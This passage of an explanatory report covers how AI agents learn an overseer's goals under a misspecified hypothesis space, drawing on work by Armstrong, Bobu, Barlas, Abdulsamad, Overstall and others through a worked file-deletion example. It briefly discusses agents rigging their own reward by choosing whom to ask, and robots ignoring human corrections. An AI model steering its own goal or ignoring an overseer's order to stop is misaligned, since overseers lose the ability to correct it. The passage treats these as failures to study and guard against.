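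The third row shows that zero expected shift isn't enough. Each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the choice of which parent to ask doesn't favour either career, but it still determines which goal the child adopts when the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which means that the true reward must be a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Ordinary Bayesian learning about what the overseer wants has this property, but a rule that treats the latest answer as the goal may not.

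The comparison agent has this protection because its goal is whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which in this example is to go straight to the mother. The same construction works for any learning process, but someone has to choose the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an overseer who wants to be able to correct how the agent learns has to give up some of this protection.

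## Detecting and guarding against a wrong hypothesis space

After ten questions about old drafts, the agent in the previous section was almost certain of H1, the hypothesis that the overseer keeps most things, even though the real rule was not among its hypotheses. Neither EIG nor VoI gave it a reason to look further. To find out whether any of its hypotheses is right, the agent has to compare its predictions with the answers, and may have to ask some questions just for that purpose.

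### Predictive checks

In a predictive check, the agent calculates how probable its model makes a result at least as extreme as the one it observed. The calculation uses a distribution that Huan and colleagues call the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions for a new question x⁺ over the current belief:

p(y | x⁺, answers so far) = Σ p(y | θ, x⁺) · p(θ | answers so far).

At odds of 3,300 to 1, this average is practically the prediction of H1 alone. H1 predicts that the overseer keeps 60% of old drafts and 80% of recent ones. Its rival H2 predicts 5% and 30%. The real overseer keeps half of each kind, so a typical result is five "keep" answers in ten:

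| | Ten old drafts | Ten recent drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of five or fewer "keep" answers under H1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Chance of five or more "keep" answers under H2 | 0.00006 | 0.15 |

Each wrong hypothesis looks acceptable on the kind of draft that led the agent to it. Only the recent drafts reveal the problem with H1, and an agent that maximises EIG never asks about them.

Suppose the agent raises an alarm when it gets five or fewer "keep" answers about ten recent drafts. If H1 is true, the alarm goes off falsely 3% of the time. With the real overseer, it goes off 62% of the time. If the agent instead asks about twenty recent drafts and raises the alarm at twelve or fewer "keep" answers, the detection rate rises to 87% with the same rate of false alarms. With old drafts alone, the agent would need more than 200 questions to do as well.

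These tests take up the overseer's time, but the agent gives up little information by running them. Once it is nearly sure of H1, it expects to learn almost nothing from any question, so it is reasonable to ask one that could prove H1 wrong.

A failed check doesn't identify the cause, because an overseer who answers at random also keeps half of each kind. To distinguish this overseer from one with an unknown rule, the agent can ask about some of the same drafts again later. Someone answering at random would repeat all five earlier answers only 3% of the time, while someone with a rule would normally repeat them all. This test doesn't work if the overseer remembers their earlier answers.

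### Situational confidence

A robot can also do this kind of check while someone is correcting it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm towards a better path. The robot's model includes a few features, such as the cup's height above the table. If distance from the person's body isn't one of them, and the person pushes the arm away but also lowers the cup slightly, an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup lower.

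Their method uses the Boltzmann model, with a parameter β for how consistently the person chooses low-cost pushes. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it from each push:

1. Measure the push and the change it makes in the known features.
2. Find the gentlest push that would have made the same change.
3. Estimate β, which is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared strengths of the two pushes.
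4. Convert β into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, using examples from people whose intentions the researchers knew.
5. Update the feature weights as usual, but scale the update by this probability.

As a simplified example, suppose a downward push of 3 units would lower the cup by the observed amount. If the person also pushed 1 unit sideways, the squared strength of the whole push is 10, compared with 9 for the downward push alone, a difference of 1. If they pushed 4 units sideways, the squared strength is 25 and the difference is 16, so the estimated β is a sixteenth as large. The robot learns much less about height from the second push.

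Twelve people corrected the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature it didn't know about. On those two, scaling the updates led to significantly lower regret than always applying them in full (p = 0.001), while the other two showed no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

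Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, report the same user study and extend the method to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over the feature weights and β, and it concludes that its model is inadequate if the most likely β is low for every set of weights. Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup past a laptop:

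| What the person cared about | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | yes | high confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 people |
| Distance from their own body | no | low confidence in every hypothesis |
| Distance from their body, with a different starting position | no | some demonstrations gave high confidence that the person cared about the laptop |
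| Height above the table | yes | unclear from one demonstration, right from all twelve |

In the third case, some paths that avoided the person happened to avoid the laptop too, so a wrong hypothesis fit them well. H1 fits the answers about old drafts for the same reason. In the fourth case, people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's cost function favoured lowering it at once, so their demonstrations looked like mistakes.

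Bobu and colleagues consider the third kind of failure the method's biggest limitation. A wrong hypothesis can fit the input so well that the remaining mismatch looks like slight noise, especially when the robot considers many hypotheses. Only more varied input can expose the error. The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong response model, since both produce a low β.

They suggest two ways to use a low β. A robot working together with a person can stop and ask for clarification, while one doing its own task nearby can ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring an unexplained nudge to a cup may be harmless, but an agent deleting files should never ignore an order to stop, because an order that none of its hypotheses explains is a reason to doubt those hypotheses.

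### Giving each answer less weight

Another approach assumes from the start that the model may be wrong. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits an answer:

p(θ | y, x) ∝ p(θ) · e^(−ω ℓ(θ, x, y)).

The learning rate ω controls how strongly each answer counts. With ℓ = −log p(y | θ, x) and ω = 1, the update is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and ω below 1, the likelihood is raised to the power ω, which statisticians call tempering.

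In the previous section, a hurried overseer gave six wrong answers in ten, and the agent's odds that it may delete the drafts rose from 9:1 to 729:1. Tempering with ω = 0.5 would raise them only to 81:1, but ten more answers like these would bring them to 729:1. For H1 and H2, tempering leaves the odds at 57:1 instead of 3,300:1 after ten questions about old drafts, and they reach 3,300:1 after twenty. Tempering gives the agent more time to discover its mistake but doesn't change which hypothesis the agent ends up favoring.

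Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use this rule both to learn from answers and to choose questions. Their Gibbs expected information gain is

GEIG(x) = Σ w(y | x) · D(posterior after y ‖ prior),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The weight w(y | x) is proportional to the average of e^(−ωℓ) over the prior, so answers that fit the hypotheses badly count for less in the choice of question.

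Other losses can do more than slow learning. When answers are numbers, weighted score matching gives less weight to those far from the predicted value. The weight is proportional to 1/√(1 + (distance/c)²), so it falls more slowly when c is larger. With c = 1, an answer 5 units from the prediction gets about a fifth of the weight of an exact match. This protects the agent from a few outliers, but it can also make the agent ignore accurate answers when its predictions are poor. Barlas and colleagues found that an existing way of setting c shrank it too quickly, so they replaced it with a gradual schedule that has three settings of its own. Score matching also doesn't work when the answer is a choice between options.

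The method was tested on four tasks, under three conditions: a correct model, outliers, and a wrong noise distribution. In the drug-sampling task, it learned more slowly than ordinary expected information gain (EIG) and so did worse when the model was correct, but the score-matching versions often did best when the model was wrong. In a task where a simulated person chose between baskets of goods, tempering with ω = 0.6 gave low errors in all three conditions. In the task of locating two signal sources, the method did better than ordinary EIG when there were outliers, but ordinary EIG coped well with the wrong noise distribution because it was only slightly wrong.

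Barlas and colleagues set ω separately for each task, partly according to how much misspecification they expected. They chose 0.2 for drug sampling because half the measurements could be outliers in one condition. An agent wouldn't know this. The choice also depends on the loss, since with ω = 0.2 on the misspecified drug tasks, tempering's results got worse as more data arrived. None of the tests removed the true hypothesis from the list.

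### Planning for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, then an imagined opponent chooses the data-generating process that makes the experiment least informative. The opponent can choose only processes within a fixed average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the experimenter's model. Without this limit, it could make every answer uninformative.

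The solution replaces EIG with Sibson's α-mutual information:

I_α(x) = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ_y [ Σ_θ p(θ) · p(y | θ, x)^α ]^(1/α).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the limit on the opponent is raised. The formula approaches ordinary EIG as α approaches 1, and every question becomes worthless as α approaches 0. The best update is tempering with ω = α, so the game justifies a rule that other methods simply adopt.

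The new criterion doesn't fix the problem for the agent that asks about drafts. With α = 0.5 and even odds, a question about an old draft scores 0.16 bits and one about a recent draft scores 0.10. Questions about old drafts score higher at all other odds too, so the agent still never asks the revealing question about a recent draft.

Scoring questions by I_α also moves the agent further from the question with the highest stakes, which is whether to delete the drafts. When α is close to 1, I_α is roughly EIG minus a penalty for how much the information varies between answers. A truthful answer about the naming style always gives 2 bits, while an answer about deleting the drafts gives 0.15 bits if it is "yes" and 3.3 bits if it is "no". With α = 0.5, the style question still scores 2 bits, but the drafts question falls from 0.47 to 0.29. The criterion guards only against gaining too little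 information and ignores the harm of losing the drafts.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the criterion on two problems where the data varied more than the model assumed. In linear regression, the error with optimal designs fell only from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at α = 0.056. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of something on different groups of people, it fell from 0.106 to 0.071 at α = 0.115. Some of that drop came from the more cautious update, because the error with randomly chosen group sizes also fell, from 0.109 to 0.090.

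Too much caution is harmful. In a second comparison on the A/B test, the error at α = 0.011 was 0.120, higher than with the standard method. In that comparison, every α of 0.147 or less led to a design that assigned all 100 people to one version, so the experimenter learned nothing about the other.

If the original model was right, this caution makes the agent ask more questions than it needs to. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and the overseer gives permission to delete the drafts. An ordinary agent is 98.8% sure and deletes them. With α = 0.5, the agent is only 96.4% sure, so the expected loss is 3.6 for deleting the drafts and 1.9 for keeping them. It needs a second "yes" to reach 98.8% and delete them. Abdulsamad and colleagues note that the method can be too conservative, that nobody knows how to set α as data accumulate, and that it doesn't yet plan a sequence of questions.

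### One model to ask and another to learn

The agent can also choose questions with a more flexible model than the one it uses to learn. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, call the first the designer model and the second the fitted model. They evaluate a design by simulating answers from the designer model, analysing them with the fitted model, and averaging the resulting loss. The designer model can give each distinct question its own average answer, with no pattern linking these averages.

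For a regression with n questions and p parameters, a version of D-optimality then minimises

p · log[(1 + κ)(n − p) − κd] − log det XᵀX.

The second term is the usual D-optimal criterion. In the first term, d is the number of repeated questions, and κ sets how widely the real average answers may vary. Repeating questions lowers the first term because the repeats measure how noisy the answers are, whether or not the fitted model is right. The repeated drafts in the predictive check served the same purpose.

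In an example with 16 questions, 10 parameters and κ = 16, the ordinary D-optimal design used 16 different questions. The robust one used 10, the fewest that can identify all the parameters, and repeated some of them. It was 85% as efficient by the ordinary criterion, so if the fitted model is right, the agent needs about 18% more answers for the same precision. The ordinary design was only 7% as efficient by the robust criterion, but this figure depends on κ. With κ = 1, the formula gives between 50% and 59%.

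The balance was less favourable to the robust design in a chemistry example, where the designer model added a smooth unknown error to a standard reaction curve. The robust design was 80% efficient if the standard curve was right, and the ordinary design was 86% efficient if the curve was wrong. A researcher would therefore prefer the robust design only if they were fairly suspicious of the curve.

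*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023), by Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, combines a separate designer model with generalised Bayesian inference. It treats ordinary Bayesian design as the special case in which the designer assumes the statistical model is true. Barlas and colleagues object that such methods assume one kind of data when choosing a question and another when learning from the answer. This inconsistency can be useful for an agent with a short list of hypotheses, since a designer model can lead it to ask about recent drafts even though H1 and H2 favour old ones. But the agent still has to choose between H1 and H2 afterwards.

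### "None of these"

The agent could instead add a hypothesis that means "none of these". It then needs a response model for an overseer it knows nothing about. This model could predict a 50% chance of "keep" for every draft. Suppose this hypothesis starts at 1%, with the rest split evenly between H1 and H2. Its probability rises to 2.4% after ten old drafts with five "keep" answers, and to 19% if the ten drafts are recent instead.

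The addition also changes which question the agent asks. At 2.4%, a question about a recent draft has an EIG of 0.008 bits, compared with 0.001 bits for a question about an old draft. Both values are tiny, but the question that can expose H1 now has the higher EIG.

This worked well partly because the real overseer happens to keep half of everything. A more general version gives each kind of draft its own unknown rate of "keep" answers, with all rates equally likely. It can describe many more overseers, but it spreads its probability across all possible rates, so the same 20 answers favour it over H1 by only 1.6 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for the 50% version.

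The "none of these" hypothesis also doesn't describe a goal, so it is unclear what the agent should do if that is the answer. If the agent assumes that an overseer with an unlisted goal wants to keep the drafts, a probability above 2% rules out deletion, because the loss is 100 against 2. The agent might then never delete anything. If it assumes that the overseer doesn't care, the hypothesis offers no protection.

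A simpler method is to let the overseer say that the goal is missing. The agent could ask, "Should I rename the files, remove old drafts, or do something else?" Suppose an overseer with an unlisted goal chooses "something else" 70% of the time and the nearest listed option otherwise, while other overseers choose "something else" 2% of the time. One "something else" answer raises the probability of a missing goal from 1% to 26%, more than the 20 answers about individual drafts did.

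An open question, such as "What should the folder look like when I've finished?", can also reveal a goal the agent hasn't considered. Expected information gain (EIG) undervalues such questions because the agent can only simulate replies from the hypotheses it already has. If none of them involves sending the folder to a colleague, no simulated reply will mention it. A sensible rule is therefore to always ask one open question early, even when a closed question has a higher EIG. A language model that regenerates its hypotheses each turn can use the reply immediately.

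### Learning a missing feature

Sometimes the overseer can't name a missing feature but can demonstrate it. In 2021, Andreea Bobu and colleagues published feature expansive reward learning, which adds a teaching step to situational confidence. When no known feature explains a correction, the robot asks the overseer to guide it from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. The feature's value should fall along this path, so the robot trains a small neural network to give each position a higher value than those after it. The robot then adds the network's output to its list of features and learns how much the overseer cares about it.

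The agent with the folder could ask the overseer to rank ten drafts by importance. The ranking gives 45 ordered pairs, and the agent can look for a property that explains them, such as the client's name.

Adding the client rule to the list changes what the old evidence supports. Suppose five of the ten old drafts in the first test were for the client, and the overseer kept all five and discarded the rest. This exact pattern has a probability of 0.0008 under H1 and 1 under the client rule. The answers that seemed compatible with H1 now favor the client rule over it by about 1,250 to 1.

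An agent that searches for a rule after seeing the answers will often find one that fits by chance. If it considered 100 properties equally plausible beforehand, each gets a hundredth of the prior, which reduces the rule's advantage to about 12 to 1. The agent should then test the rule on new drafts. A larger hypothesis space also makes later errors harder to detect, because more of the overseer's answers will fit something in it.

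### Questions that separate rival models

Statisticians have designs for testing one model against another. Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced the best-known criterion, T-optimality, in 1975. If the first model predicts η₁(x) and the second predicts η₂(x, θ₂), the design maximises

min over θ₂ of Σ π(x) [η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ₂)]².

The design maximizes the difference that remains between the two models after the second model's parameters are fitted to match the first as closely as possible.

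In the previous section, an overseer's rating was x², but the agent fitted a straight line and asked only about x = 0 and x = 1. The line y = x passes through both points, so the answers showed no error in the fit. The T-optimal design puts half the questions at x = 0.5 and a quarter at each end. Even the best-fitting line then misses by 1/8 at all three points. If the rating is in fact linear, this design requires 41% more answers than the D-optimal design to estimate the line equally well.

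A Bayesian agent can get a similar result by maximising EIG about which model is right. To decide between H1 and the client rule, it would compare drafts of the same age made for different clients. Barlas and colleagues point out that many robust methods assume the true model is in a known set of candidates. Such designs can choose well among those candidates but can't add new ones.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

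| Remedy | What it can handle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive checks, situational confidence | a mismatch that shows up in the answers | a wrong hypothesis that fits the answers so far |
| Tempering, max-min design | overconfidence from noisy answers | a missing goal |
| Score matching | a few wild numerical answers | choices between options |
| Separate designer model | a set of questions that would hide an error | the wrong choice of action afterwards |
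| "Something else", open questions | a goal that the overseer can name | a goal that the overseer doesn't think to mention |
| Feature learning | a property that the overseer can demonstrate | a property with too few examples |
| T-optimality | a choice between listed models | a model that nobody listed |

None of these measures directly fixes a wrong choice set, and they all depend on an overseer who responds with some care. If overseers approve requests without reading them, tempering only slows the damage.

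### Actions that need no answer

An agent can avoid some of these problems by choosing an action that does little harm under any goal. Suppose it can move the drafts to an archive folder. Archiving them has a loss of 0.5 if the overseer wanted them deleted and 1 if the overseer wanted them left in place. The expected loss is 0.55, compared with 1.8 for leaving them and 10 for deleting them. If asking a question has a loss of 1, the agent should archive the drafts without asking.

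This conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities. A question can't improve the expected outcome by more than the expected loss of the best action available without asking, and that loss can't exceed the worst-case loss of each available action. Archiving never loses more than 1, so no question about the drafts is worth more than 1. The same limit applies if there are goals that aren't on the list, provided that archiving loses no more than 1 under them.

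That condition can fail if another program reads the drafts from their original location. Moving them might break that program, and the overseer might not notice for weeks. An action is reversible in practice only if someone discovers the mistake while it can still be undone. The agent should therefore report what it moved and how to restore it.

If every action the agent could take on the files could do serious harm, it should leave them alone until it has a reliable answer. After a failed predictive check, another closed question may only make the agent more confident in a wrong hypothesis, so an open question is better. If the overseer is away, leaving the old drafts in the folder for another day loses at most 2 in this example, while a wrong deletion loses 100. Waiting is harder to justify when delay does damage, such as when a full disk is about to stop a service. The agent then needs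 a fallback that the overseer approved in advance, because it can't rely on its own hypotheses to choose one.
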